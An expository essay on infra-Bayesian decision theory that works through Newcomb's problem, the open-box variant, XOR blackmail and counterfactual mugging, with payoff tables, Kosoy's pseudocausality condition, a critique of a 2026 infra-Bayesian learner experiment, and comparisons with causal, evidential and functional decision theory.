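The error has to occur outside the prediction, so suppose that the predictor always reads the player's policy correctly but, one time in ten, fills the box as if it had read the other policy. Players can't distinguish this from a misreading because they see only the contents. The hypothesis now excludes a contradiction between the policy that the predictor read and the policy that the player follows.

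| | Predictor read one-boxing | Predictor read two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $900,000 | Unlimited | $900,000 |
| Two-boxing | Unlimited | $101,000 | $101,000 |

The worst-case values are the ones that evidential decision theory (EDT) uses, so the player switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at the same break-even accuracy as EDT, 0.5005. On the loss scale, one-boxing scores about 0.101 and two-boxing about 0.899.

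The restriction to definite policies matters for losses as well. If a player could two-box at random one time in ten, a tenth of the probability would vanish in the branch where the predictor read one-boxing, and the expected loss there would fall from 0.101 to 0.091. In the other branch it would be lower still. Occasional two-boxing would look like an improvement, but only because the calculation assigns no loss to contradictions.

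If the predictor's accuracy is unknown but lies between 0.5 and 0.7, a maximin player with a coin mixes the two acts evenly. Without the coin, the infra-Bayesian player one-boxes, because the worst-case expected payoff is $500,000 for one-boxing and only $301,000 for two-boxing.

If a player has a definite policy, a predictor that reads policies and one that tracks acts will fill the boxes in the same way, because the policy determines the act.

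### Many rounds

When the game repeats, the hypothesis leaves open what the predictor read in each new round, so the reasoning for one round applies to every round. Always one-boxing guarantees an expected $900,000 a round, more than any other policy guarantees.

For a learner, this is one hypothesis among many. A learner has low regret here if its average earnings approach what the best policy for the true hypothesis guarantees. If this hypothesis is true, a low-regret learner's share of two-boxing must shrink towards zero, because continuing to two-box in one round out of twenty would cost it an average of about $40,000 a round.

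The conclusion depends on the learner's ability to tell this hypothesis from its rivals. One rival is that the box has a 90% chance of being full whatever the player's policy. A habitual one-boxer's record fits both hypotheses equally well, and on the rival hypothesis two-boxing would earn $1,000 more. The learner can tell them apart only by sometimes taking both boxes. Each empty box in these tests is nine times as likely if the predictor reads the learner's policy, so three in a row favour the policy-reading hypothesis by 729 to 1. If that hypothesis is true, each test costs an expected $799,000. To do well whichever hypothesis is true, the learner has to keep testing, but less and less often.

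These tests give the right answer because the policy determines when they happen, so a predictor that has read the policy foresees them and usually leaves those boxes empty. Tests at random moments would mostly find full boxes, which would favour the rival hypothesis.

The theory limits how far ahead the predictor may look. It allows a predictor that fills today's box only if the player will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the player to one-box forever. With the second predictor, two-boxing even once would change what is in the box today, no matter how far in the future it happened. The proof that a best policy exists requires such effects to weaken the further ahead the act is.

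### The Newcomb experiment of 2026

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and tested it on the small game. They used the policy-reading predictor described earlier, whose chance of predicting one-boxing depends on its accuracy α and on p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. They varied α from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes.

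In each episode, the agent calculates the expected payoff of each candidate value of p, including mixed ones. It picks the best value and draws an act from it. The program then passes both the policy and the act to the simulated game.

The agent two-boxed when α was below 0.55 and one-boxed when α was above it, as it should. From the payoff formula, the best achievable average falls from $6 at an accuracy of 0.5 to $5.50 at 0.55, and then climbs to $10 for a perfect predictor. The agent's earnings followed this curve. (Mixed policies never do better in this game, because the expected payoff changes at a constant rate as p rises. They do matter in some of the other games on which the agent reached the optimum, such as versions of Death in Damascus.)

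The result confirms that the program calculates correctly, but it is not evidence about learning. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so its beliefs were the same after 1,000 episodes as before the first. The repetition only averaged out chance variation.

The agent also did not use most of the theory. Because the accuracy was known, each policy had a single expected payoff, so there was no range of possibilities over which to take a worst case and nothing for the offset to record. The program linked policy and forecast directly, so the agent did not need an unlimited reward or any deletion of probability. Any program that maximised the same formula would have behaved the same way.

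#### Does it beat the classical theories?

The paper's abstract reports that the agent picked the best strategy, "outperforming classical decision theory agents". The experiment compares the agent's earnings with the calculated optimum, while the comparison with other decision theories rests on an argument about what their followers would do.

The arithmetic supports the paper's claim about causal decision theory (CDT). When the predictor's accuracy is 0.8, for instance, a player who always takes both boxes averages $3, while the agent averages $8. Below an accuracy of 0.55, the two do equally well.

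EDT is also a classical theory, and in its usual form it one-boxes above 0.55 and earns exactly as much as the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues concede that EDT one-boxes here, but object that it does so for a different reason, gets the causal structure wrong and can choose badly in similar games. They may be right, and the usual example is a blackmail problem, but bad choices in other games don't change the result in this one. Here the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms only one of the two main classical theories.

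They could have challenged EDT more strongly. Their predictor reads policies, so by the tickle defence, EDT recommends two-boxing to a player who already knows their own value of p. If the player instead uses EDT to choose p, it recommends one-boxing.

The same is true of CDT, so the comparison with CDT is less impressive than the dollar figures suggest. In the simulation, the agent selects p first and the program then computes the forecast from p, so the choice of p causes the box to be full or empty in the ordinary sense. A follower of CDT choosing a policy at that point would also set p to 1 whenever α was above 0.55. The agent's advantage comes from choosing a policy before the forecast, rather than from worst-case reasoning. The follower of CDT in the comparison chooses an act after the forecast.

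### Does the encoding assume its own answer?

Critics of the Nirvana trick make the more basic complaint that it presents the modeller's own assumption as a solution. The modeller wants the player to ignore the cases in which the forecast is wrong, so the modeller attaches an infinite reward to them, and the worst-case rule then ignores them. They argue that the modeller could have crossed those cases out by hand at the start, leaving a choice between a million and a thousand, which requires no new decision theory.

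Kosoy first replies that the version with contributions no longer needs the infinite reward. Kosoy calls this a detail, and I don't think it would persuade the critic much, since the new version still excludes a case, only more neatly.

The main reply is that the critic is looking at the wrong stage. CDT and EDT start with a player who already knows how the game works, in whatever form the theory prefers, whereas Kosoy is interested in an agent that has to find out. Ordinary reinforcement learners can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games with predictors. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it, as long as the game satisfies pseudocausality (roughly, the outcome must not depend on what the player would do in a situation that never comes up). The learner doesn't know in advance that the game contains a predictor. It has hypotheses with and without predictors, and the regret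 guarantee ensures that it ends up doing at least as well as the true hypothesis allows.

I think this is a good answer to the charge that the theory is empty. A hypothesis that treats a false forecast as a contradiction predicts what the player will find in the boxes, and the test rounds could show that prediction to be wrong. If a player two-boxes against a supposedly perfect predictor and gets $1,001,000, the hypothesis is ruled out and the learner must use the remaining ones.

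But the answer credits the learning rather than the encoding, and the closed-box game is a weak example of that learning, because ordinary reinforcement learners already learn to one-box when the forecast tracks the act. Someone also has to include hypotheses about predictors among those the learner considers. And the guarantee describes what a learner should achieve but gives no practical way to achieve it. Kosoy has acknowledged that a learner could meet the guarantee by blindly trying one policy after another, and that this would miss the point, because a good learner should exploit regularities in how the predictor behaves. When Kosoy wrote this reply, nobody had published an algorithm with a good regret bound for the full class of games the theory covers.

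A player does not have to be pessimistic to one-box in Newcomb's problem. An optimist could judge each policy by its best case and attach an unlimited penalty to every mismatch. At 90% accuracy, the optimist would value one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, and so would one-box too. A pessimist with the same penalty would regard every policy as infinitely bad and have no reason to prefer any of them. Kosoy accepts that the two approaches agree here but defends the worst-case rule because it lets the learner know how much it is sure to earn if a hypothesis is true, which a best-case rule does not.

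## Open boxes and a predictor that sometimes errs

In the closed-box game, the player learns after every round whether the forecast was right. When both boxes are transparent, the player can't always learn this. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects the player to take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. A player who finds the large box empty knows the predictor expected them to take both boxes if it were full. That forecast may be wrong, but the player can't show it in that round because the box isn't full.

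A pair of words can name each of the four policies in this game, with the instruction for an empty box first. A both/one player takes both boxes if the large one is empty and only the large one if it is full. Against a perfect predictor, the policies do as follows:

| Policy (if empty / if full) | What the player finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one/one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| both/one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
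| one/both | Empty box | $0 |
| both/both | Empty box | $1,000 |

### Choosing with the money in view

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses this game to ask how players should use what they observe to update their beliefs. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who sees a full box compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) now agrees. One-boxing was good news about a closed box, but it can't be news about a box the player has already looked into. (If the player is certain that the predictor never errs, two-boxing from a full box has probability zero and EDT can't assign it a value. Any chance of error removes this difficulty.)

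Both theories also recommend taking both boxes when one is empty, since $1,000 is better than nothing. Their followers are therefore both/both players, who take both boxes whatever they see. If the predictor is 99% accurate, they find the $1,000,000 one time in a hundred and average $11,000.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) compares three players who face a predictor of this accuracy. Those who follow CDT and EDT take both boxes and usually find the large one empty, while the one who follows functional decision theory takes only the large box and usually finds the million.

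The third player treats her observation differently. The other two use the sight of the full box to revise their probabilities. She uses it to identify which output of her decision procedure she is choosing, namely the output for the input "full box". She then works out what the predictor would probably have done given each possible output:

one-boxing from a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

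two-boxing from a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Her output for an empty box doesn't affect the forecast, so she takes both boxes in that case. This earns her an average of $10 more per round than one/one.

With prizes M and T and accuracy α, the both/one policy is better than both/both when

α > M/(2M − T)

The threshold is about 0.526 in the small game and 0.50025 in the standard one. Both are lower than the closed-box figures of 0.55 and 0.5005, because this player gives up the small prize only when the large box is full.

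The obvious objection is that she can see both the million and the $1,000, so no uncertainty remains that could justify leaving the $1,000 behind. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* answers with a comparison to the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller from the desert only if he expects the traveller to pay him in town. Once they are in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who would refuse to pay would probably not have been rescued. The comparison makes one-boxing look more sensible, though some of its appeal may come from the feeling that the traveller owes the driver something, whereas the player owes the predictor nothing.

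Functional decision theory also needs an account of how the rest of the world depends on a decision procedure's output. *Functional Decision Theory* takes this account as given and calls finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of the theory.

A trial-and-error learner that keeps separate averages for full and empty boxes will end up two-boxing, as CDT and EDT recommend. A full box always pays $1,001,000 to a two-boxer and $1,000,000 to a one-boxer, so trying each act once is enough, whatever the predictor bases its predictions on. The learner then two-boxes when the box is full, and rarely sees another full box. A learner that ignored the contents and kept one average per act would in effect be playing the closed-box game. Against a predictor that tracks acts, it would learn to one-box and would earn far more than the learner that used the contents.

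### A wrong forecast that the player can't refute

As in the closed-box game, the infra-Bayesian player's hypothesis leaves open which policy the predictor read and excludes any case in which the player contradicts that reading. With a perfect predictor, the open-box game looks like this:

| Player's policy | Predictor read one/one or both/one | Predictor read one/both | Predictor read both/both | Worst case |
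|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | $1,000,000 | $0 | Excluded | $0 |
| both/one | $1,000,000 | Excluded | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| one/both | Excluded | $0 | Excluded | $0 |
| both/both | Excluded | Excluded | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policy, both/one, ties with both/both at $1,000. The reason is in the fourth column. Suppose the player's policy is both/one and the predictor reads it as both/both. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the player sees this and takes both, just as a both/both player would. The predictor was wrong about what the player would do with a full box, but the player never sees one, so no contradiction occurs. The case therefore stays in the hypothesis and sets the worst-case payoff.

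A player who settles on both/both finds an empty box and collects $1,000 in every round. This is what the hypothesis guarantees, so by the theory's own standard the player has no regret and no reason to change. A player who settles on both/one finds $1 million every time, which is also consistent with the hypothesis, but the worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer this policy.

A tie-breaking rule can make matters worse. One natural rule is to prefer a policy that does at least as well in every case and better in some. If an excluded case counts as an unlimited reward, the preferred policy is both/both, because it contradicts the predictor in a case where both/one earns only a million.

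The difficulty comes from the way the hypothesis describes the game. Kosoy and Appel's original treatment also allows a more general kind of hypothesis that directly lists what each policy leads to, as the first table does. They call a problem acausal if it needs this form. A player with such a hypothesis chooses as an updateless player would, even against a perfect predictor.

This player also keeps to the plan after looking. With the 99% predictor, after a full box, the one-boxing plan has a scale of 0.99 and an offset of $10 for the case that didn't happen, an empty box, so it is still worth $990,010. The two-boxing plan has a scale of 0.01, because a full box was unlikely under it, and it is still worth $11,000.

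The general form doesn't break the game into steps in which the current state and act determine what can happen next, which makes it harder to design a practical learning algorithm. Kosoy and Appel also admit that assuming the player starts with the right hypothesis is a kind of cheating. They are more interested in whether a player who starts with many hypotheses can learn to play well.

### Pseudocausality

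Pseudocausality is the condition that separates the open-box game with a perfect predictor from games the infra-Bayesian learner can handle. Call everything the player sees and does in one round a course of play. For a policy π, define two sets:

- S(π) contains the courses of play that have positive probability when the player follows π and the predictor has foreseen π.
- C(π) contains the courses of play in which every act is the one that π prescribes, whatever the player happens to see.

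A game satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π\* such that, for every policy π,

if S(π) ⊆ C(π\*), then π is also optimal.

In other words, anyone with a suboptimal policy must have some chance of doing something that π\* forbids. The closed-box game meets this condition because one-boxing is optimal and a two-boxer visibly departs from it in every round.

The open-box game with a perfect predictor has two optimal policies, both/one and one/one, and neither passes the test. Both/one fails because a both/both player always sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as both/one prescribes, yet earns only $1,000. One/one fails because a one/both player always sees an empty box and takes only that box, as one/one prescribes, yet earns nothing. No optimal policy can serve as π\*, so the game violates pseudocausality.

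#### The theorem

The theorem concerns a game repeated without end. Let d be the discount factor, so that each round counts d times as much as the one before, and scale the weights to add up to 1. Losses run from 0 to 1 in each round. Write L\* for the lowest expected loss per round that any policy achieves when the predictor reads it correctly. Write W(d) for the lowest worst-case loss under the infra-Bayesian hypothesis, in the version that deletes contradictions. If the game satisfies pseudocausality, then

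W(d) → L\* as d → 1

If a player's worst-case loss under the hypothesis approaches W(d) as d approaches 1, their loss in the real game approaches L\*. So a sufficiently patient player whose worst-case loss is close to W(d) also plays the real game almost optimally.

One half of the proof shows that W(d) can't be lower than L\*, because the hypothesis allows for a predictor that is always right about the player.

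For the other half, suppose the player follows π\* in every round. By pseudocausality, any misreading that makes the player lose more than L\* has some chance of producing a contradiction. A round has only finitely many possible readings, so the largest share of probability that can survive such a misreading is some number s below 1. After m of these misreadings, at most sᵐ of the probability survives, and the total loss can't exceed that. If m is large, this bound is close to zero. If m is small, the misreadings affect too few rounds to matter much to a patient player. Either way, the loss falls to L\*.

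#### When the forecast is about an empty box

With a small change to the rules, the infra-Bayesian player succeeds even against a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it expects the player to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then one/both. The predictor foresees that this player would leave the $1,000 behind if the large box were empty, so it fills the box, and the player takes both for $1,001,000. A one/one player gets $1,000,000, and the other two policies earn $1,000. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes when the large one is empty, so they get $1,000.

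The worst case for each policy now equals its real payoff. If the predictor mispredicts a one/both player and leaves the box empty, the player takes only the empty box. That contradicts the prediction, so the hypothesis excludes the case. The game satisfies pseudocausality for the same reason. Players with the two worst policies take both boxes when the box is empty, and a one/one player takes only one when it is full, so each of them does something a one/both player never does.

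In this version, the player has to be willing to make a bad situation worse so that it won't arise. If the predictor wrongly expects them to be unwilling, the situation arises anyway, and the player can prove the prediction wrong by making it worse. In the original version, the player has to be willing to make a good situation slightly worse so that it will arise. If the predictor makes the same mistake there, the good situation doesn't arise, so the player has no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

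### Letting the predictor err

This case uses the original rule, except that the predictor sometimes errs in the player's favour. It always fills the box for a player who would one-box on seeing it full. With probability ε, it also fills the box for a player who would take both.

A both/one player always finds a full box and gets $1,000,000. A both/both player gets $1,001,000 with probability ε and $1,000 otherwise, which averages

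$1,000 + ε × $1,000,000

One-boxing from a full box is therefore the better policy when ε is below 0.999, or below 1 − T/M for general prizes. EDT one-boxes in the closed-box game under the same condition, since the probability of finding a full box is 1 − ε higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers. With the box open, EDT two-boxes at every value of ε, as CDT does.

Any ε above zero also restores pseudocausality. A both/both player will sometimes see a full box and take both, which a both/one player never does. The theorem therefore applies, and a patient infra-Bayesian player should learn to one-box when the box is full.

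#### Why one round isn't enough

On the loss scale from the closed-box game, $1,001,000 counts as 0, $1,000,000 as about 0.001 and $1,000 as about 0.999.

Suppose the game lasts one round and the predictor reads the player as both/both. With probability 1 − ε the box is empty, and both/one and both/both players each lose 0.999. With probability ε the box is full. The both/both player then takes everything and loses 0. The both/one player takes one box, which contradicts the reading, so the theory deletes this case and it contributes 0 to the loss. The two policies therefore have the same worst-case loss, 0.999 × (1 − ε), even though one of them actually earns a million.

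More rounds break the tie because a contradiction in any round deletes the whole course of play, including the losses from earlier rounds. A both/one player whom the predictor misreads in all n rounds avoids a contradiction only if every box is empty, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Their average loss per round is therefore

0.999 × (1 − ε)ⁿ

A both/both player contradicts nothing, so their average loss stays at 0.999 × (1 − ε) however long the game lasts. The both/one policy is already ahead in a two-round game, though only by about 0.01 when ε = 0.01.

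A predictor that misreads the player in every round is not always the worst possibility, however. In a long game, the both/one player can do worse if the predictor misreads them in some rounds and reads them correctly in the rest, because less of the probability disappears. The last column of this table allows for every such pattern:

| Rounds (n), with ε = 0.01 | (1 − ε)ⁿ | Average loss, both/both | Average loss, both/one, misread every round | Worst average loss, both/one |
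|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 700 | 0.00088 | 0.989 | 0.00088 | 0.053 |

At 700 rounds, the most harmful pattern has 99 misreadings, because each further one would remove more loss than it added. The worst average loss keeps falling as the game gets longer, to about 0.004 at 10,000 rounds, and eventually reaches 0.001, the player's loss when the predictor reads them correctly.

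The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If the predictor errs once in 10,000 rounds instead of once in 100, the player needs about a hundred times as many to get the same reassurance. A better predictor therefore makes the open-box game harder to learn, and a perfect one makes it impossible to learn in this way.

#### Using a larger reward instead

One round is enough in the older version of the theory, which gives an unlimited reward for contradictions. If the predictor misreads a both/one player, the box may be full and the player may get that reward, which makes the case infinitely good. The worst case for both/one is then that the predictor reads the player correctly, which is worth $1,000,000.

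A limited reward would have to be very large to have the same effect. With ε = 0.01, the misread player has a 1% chance of the reward and a 99% chance of $1,000. For this to be worth at least $1,000,000, the reward must be about $99.9 million. Deleting the probability is equivalent to a reward of $1,001,000 in every round, including earlier ones, so the total takes many rounds to become large enough.

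Aryal and colleagues have not tested any of this. Their learner handles only stateless problems, so it never has to decide what to do after seeing the money.

### Should a rational learner succeed when there are no errors?

Kosoy leans towards the view that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in games that violate pseudocausality, though she calls this debatable. An updateless agent follows its best policy even after seeing something its own assumptions rule out. A learner can't do this, because when it sees something impossible under one of its hypotheses, it has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others. Kosoy calls the alternative being "too updateless".

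Kosoy connects this to the question of which games are fair tests of a decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed an early relative of functional decision theory, noted that some decision problems favour agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nobody concludes that ignoring the alphabet is irrational, so theorists need a way to rule out such problems. Kosoy proposes that a fair game must satisfy pseudocausality, because otherwise agents can't learn to play it.

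This sacrifices reflective consistency, the property that an agent approves in advance of what it will later do. Before the forecast, every player would like to be someone who one-boxes on seeing a full box. Kosoy would give up this consistency in games that violate pseudocausality. She says that another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, considers it so important that he would give up Bayesian updating to keep it.

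The critic who objected to the Nirvana trick in the closed-box game thinks the open-box failure is not a special case but confirms that the trick only reproduces what the modeller built into it. He also thinks learning agents should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy replied that there is probably an impossibility theorem here, but she didn't supply one.

The critic has a point about this particular game. A learner could try each of the four policies in turn and keep an average payoff for each. In rounds when it followed both/one, the predictor would fill the box, and the learner would soon find that this policy earns a million. It would never have to act on an impossible observation, because a full box is impossible only for players who would take both boxes on seeing it full.

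But this method scales poorly. With two acts, the number of policies doubles with each added situation the player might face, so 20 situations give more than a million policies. It is also the kind of blind trial and error that Kosoy thinks misses the point.

Kosoy's boundary is also less sharp in practice than in theory. A game in which the predictor errs once in a billion rounds satisfies pseudocausality and so counts as fair. But a player who will live through only a thousand rounds can hardly distinguish it from the game without errors, and the theorem is almost no help to them. Kosoy's condition identifies what a learner can achieve in the limit, and a standard for shorter lives would need to specify a minimum chance of error.

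Kosoy later corrected part of her argument, after her spouse pointed out that she had misdescribed infra-Bayesian physicalism. In this later version of the theory, hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations running in it, instead of only what the agent will observe. Kosoy now thinks pseudocausality is not quite the right fairness condition for an agent that uses this version. In a straightforward repeated version of the open-box game, the agent would one-box on seeing a full box even if the predictor never erred. This may be because a predictor that runs the agent's program on a full box makes that situation part of the world, even if the real box stays empty.

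The physicalist agent still doesn't always choose as an updateless agent would, and Kosoy gives two examples. In the first, the player presses button A or button B and then plays the closed-box game. The predictor fills the box only if the player would one-box after pressing either button. An updateless player one-boxes. A physicalist agent might two-box, because it regards a version of itself that pressed the unintended button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable.

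In the second example, one observation is impossible whatever the player's policy. The light is always red, but the predictor fills the box only if the player would one-box after seeing green and pressing at least one of the buttons. An updateless player would one-box on seeing green, but takes both boxes because the light is red. A physicalist agent might two-box even on green, because an agent that remembers seeing an impossible light has reason to doubt everything it believed about the game. Kosoy's original argument is most convincing in cases like this. She concludes that there may still be room for a fairness condition weaker than pseudocausality but stricter than the one defenders of updateless decision theory have in mind.

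## Repeated blackmail and coin-toss games

In the closed-box game, evidential decision theory (EDT) and the infra-Bayesian player make the same choice at any known accuracy. They can disagree when the player sees something before choosing, as in the open-box game with occasional errors. Two other games show the difference more clearly, because there the infra-Bayesian player finds the best policy in a single round, even against a perfect predictor.

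### A letter about termites

A householder has heard a rumour that her house has termites. The rumour has a 1% chance of being true, and an infestation would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The letter says that either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. The predictor sends the letter only if this statement is true.

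The game is called XOR blackmail, after the logicians' "exclusive or". Yudkowsky objects to the name in *termite dilemma*, because this is not what people normally mean by blackmail. (The sender didn't bring the termites and doesn't threaten to.)

A follower of EDT pays because, given the letter, paying means that there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing means that there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) refuses because paying doesn't affect whether there are termites and leaves her $1,000 poorer either way.

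Refusing is the better policy. Someone who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is free of termites, which is 99% of the time, and so loses an average of $990 in payments on top of $10,000 in termite damage. Someone who would refuse loses an average of only $10,000, all from termites.

The game first appeared with larger sums. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an artificial agent that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code sends a similar message asking for $100 million. An agent that follows EDT pays 99.6% of the time, although the scandal costs only $600,000 on average and paying does nothing to prevent it.

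Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. *Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a householder who has termites and considers what would have happened if she had paid. If she follows CDT, she concludes that she would still have received the letter, so the supposedly perfect predictor would have been wrong. If she follows functional decision theory, she concludes that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter, and that she would still have had termites.

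### A blackmailer who errs one time in twenty

*Functional Decision Theory* leaves the fallible predictor as an exercise, so the figures below add to the published accounts. Suppose the forecast is wrong 5% of the time, whatever the householder would do and whether or not there are termites. The sender can no longer guarantee that the letter's statement is true, so the letter describes the sender's procedure instead.

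If she would pay, the letter comes when the house is sound and the forecast is right, or when it has termites and the forecast is wrong:

chance of a letter = 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941

chance of termites, given the letter = 0.0005 / 0.941 ≈ 0.05%

If she would refuse, the error rates change places:

chance of a letter = 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059

chance of termites, given the letter = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 16%

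| Policy | Letters in 1,000 rounds | Infested houses among them | Average loss after a letter | Average loss over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 941 | 0.5 | $1,531 | $10,941 |
| Refuse | 59 | 9.5 | $161,017 | $10,000 |

An EDT agent still pays, because her expected loss after receiving a letter is $1,531 if she pays and $161,017 if she refuses. This policy costs her an average of $941 a round, and she would follow it at any accuracy above about 51.3%. A more accurate blackmailer also earns more from her, because she receives a letter more often when her house is sound.

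### What EDT leaves out

The infra-Bayesian player also takes account of the rounds in which no letter comes. This table splits each policy's average loss per round into two parts:

| Policy | Loss in rounds with a letter | Loss in rounds without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,441 | $9,500 | $10,941 |
| Refuse | $9,500 | $500 | $10,000 |

An EDT player who receives the letter considers only the first column, divided by the chance of getting a letter. Paying looks better there because nearly all of a payer's infestations fall in the second column. The infra-Bayesian player keeps the second column as an offset when the letter arrives, so she still compares the totals and refuses to pay.

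As in the closed-box game, her hypothesis deletes any case in which she contradicts the policy that the blackmailer read, but this doesn't affect the result. If the blackmailer misreads a refuser as a payer, most of the probability disappears when she refuses, leaving a loss of $9,500 from termites without a letter. This is less than the $10,000 she loses when the blackmailer reads her correctly, so a correct reading is still her worst case. A correct reading is also the worst case for a payer, who loses $10,941.

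### Can EDT be defended here?

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but explain its appeal fairly. On their account, someone who wants to know how well an act would turn out need only consider the worlds in which they do it, and how likely each state of affairs is in those worlds. In the blackmail case, this reasoning favours paying, because among people who have received a letter, those who pay do lose less.

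A defender who relies on this comparison has to explain why it should count only people who receive letters. In 1,000 rounds, payers and refusers each have ten infested houses on average. Paying changes who gets letters, and payers do well after a letter because hundreds of the letters go to owners of sound houses who would not have received them as refusers.

Lewis charged EDT with "managing the news" and said it commends the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's reply that the ostrich comparison fits only theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance with a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT doesn't recommend the pill, but think it still goes wrong by treating news as a reason to act.

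They prefer an example without an exotic predictor. A prisoner's captors toss a fair coin, and if it lands tails they will torture him. In each of two rounds he sees a light that matches the coin 90% of the time, red for tails and green for heads. When the light is red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

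He now sees red. If he isn't someone who pays, the chance of torture is 90%. If he is, he may have rigged this light himself, or it may be a second light that followed a green one, so the chance is lower. EDT therefore tells him to pay, although paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this stronger evidence against EDT than XOR blackmail. However, their calculation, unlike the termite game, depends on a disputed question about how to update when one doesn't know which round it is. On one rival view, paying isn't evidence of a better outcome.

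The tickle defence is more promising than *Functional Decision Theory* allows. In that paper, the letter is certain to be true, so refusing to pay would prove that the follower of EDT has termites. She therefore pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

Once the blackmailer can err, EDT's recommendation depends on what his forecast is based on. Suppose he reads her policy, which she also knows. If she knows that she is a payer, the chance of termites is 0.05% whether or not she pays this time, so refusing saves her $1,000. If she knows that she is a refuser, the chance is 16% either way, and refusing still saves her $1,000. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and EDT and CDT both recommend it. But if the forecast tracks the act itself, knowing her policy doesn't remove the correlation between her act and termites, and EDT still recommends paying.

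### A coin toss that has already happened

The second game is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for $100. On tails, it gives the player $10,000 if it predicts that they would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the game with heads and tails swapped. In his version, the player first hears of the deal after the toss, so they cannot make a binding promise.

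Against a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor has accuracy α, they are worth

paying: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × α × $10,000

refusing: 0.5 × (1 − α) × $10,000

Paying is better when α is above 0.505. This threshold comes from the closed-box formula, 1/2 + T/(2M), with T = $100 and M = $10,000.

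After heads, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because paying costs $100 and brings nothing. Paying may be good evidence that the predictor expected payment, but the prediction affects the player's money only on tails. Once the player has seen heads, the correlation gives an EDT agent no reason to pay, unlike in the termite game, where the agent acts on a correlation that it would do better to ignore.

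The infra-Bayesian player pays. With a 95% accurate predictor, the two policies have these average payoffs per round:

| Policy | From heads | From tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$50 | $4,750 | $4,700 |
| Refuse | $0 | $250 | $250 |

When the coin lands heads, the tails column becomes the offset, so paying is still worth $4,700 to this player and refusing is still worth $250. The worst case is again that the predictor reads the policy correctly. If the predictor has read "refuse" and the player pays, the player contradicts the reading on heads, which removes half of the probability and the losses that go with it.

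Both games also satisfy pseudocausality, so the theorem from the open-box game applies when there are many rounds. A player who gives in to blackmail sometimes hands over money, and a player who refuses to pay in the coin-toss game sometimes keeps the $100, so in either game a player with the worse policy has some chance of visibly departing from the better one.

### Why reward learners fail

Kosoy claims that ordinary reinforcement learners learn to one-box when the forecast correlates with their choice, but fail when either the blackmail or the coin-toss game is repeated. The reason is which rewards they compare.

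Suppose a learner keeps separate averages of its losses from paying and from refusing after a letter. If the blackmailer predicts its acts with 95% accuracy, the average loss approaches $1,531 for paying and $161,017 for refusing, so the learner comes to pay. To see the advantage of refusing, it would need to notice that payers get sixteen times as many letters as refusers, but neither average records how often letters come.

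If the blackmailer reads policies instead, Kosoy's claim needs a qualification. While the learner's policy stays fixed, the chance of termites after a letter is the same whether the learner pays or refuses, so refusing is $1,000 better. A patient learner that re-estimates the value of both acts after every change of policy will gradually shift towards refusing, which is also the best policy. In the closed-box game, the same method leads it to two-box, which leaves it worse off.

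A learner that combines all its past rounds gets the opposite result. In periods when it mostly refuses, it gets few letters, and a larger share of them mean termites, so refusing has a bad average. In periods when it mostly pays, nearly all its letters go to houses without termites. Paying therefore looks better overall, although refusing is better in each period. With an exploration rate of 0.1, such a learner can end up favouring payment in about 99% of rounds. In the closed-box game, the same mistake kept it one-boxing and raised its income.

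In the coin-toss game, it makes no difference whether the predictor reads policies or tracks acts. Paying after heads always brings −$100 and refusing always brings $0, so a learner has accurate averages after trying each act once. From then on it refuses, except when it explores. The money it occasionally receives on tails doesn't count towards either act. With a 95% accurate predictor, a learner that always refuses earns $4,450 a round less than one that always pays.

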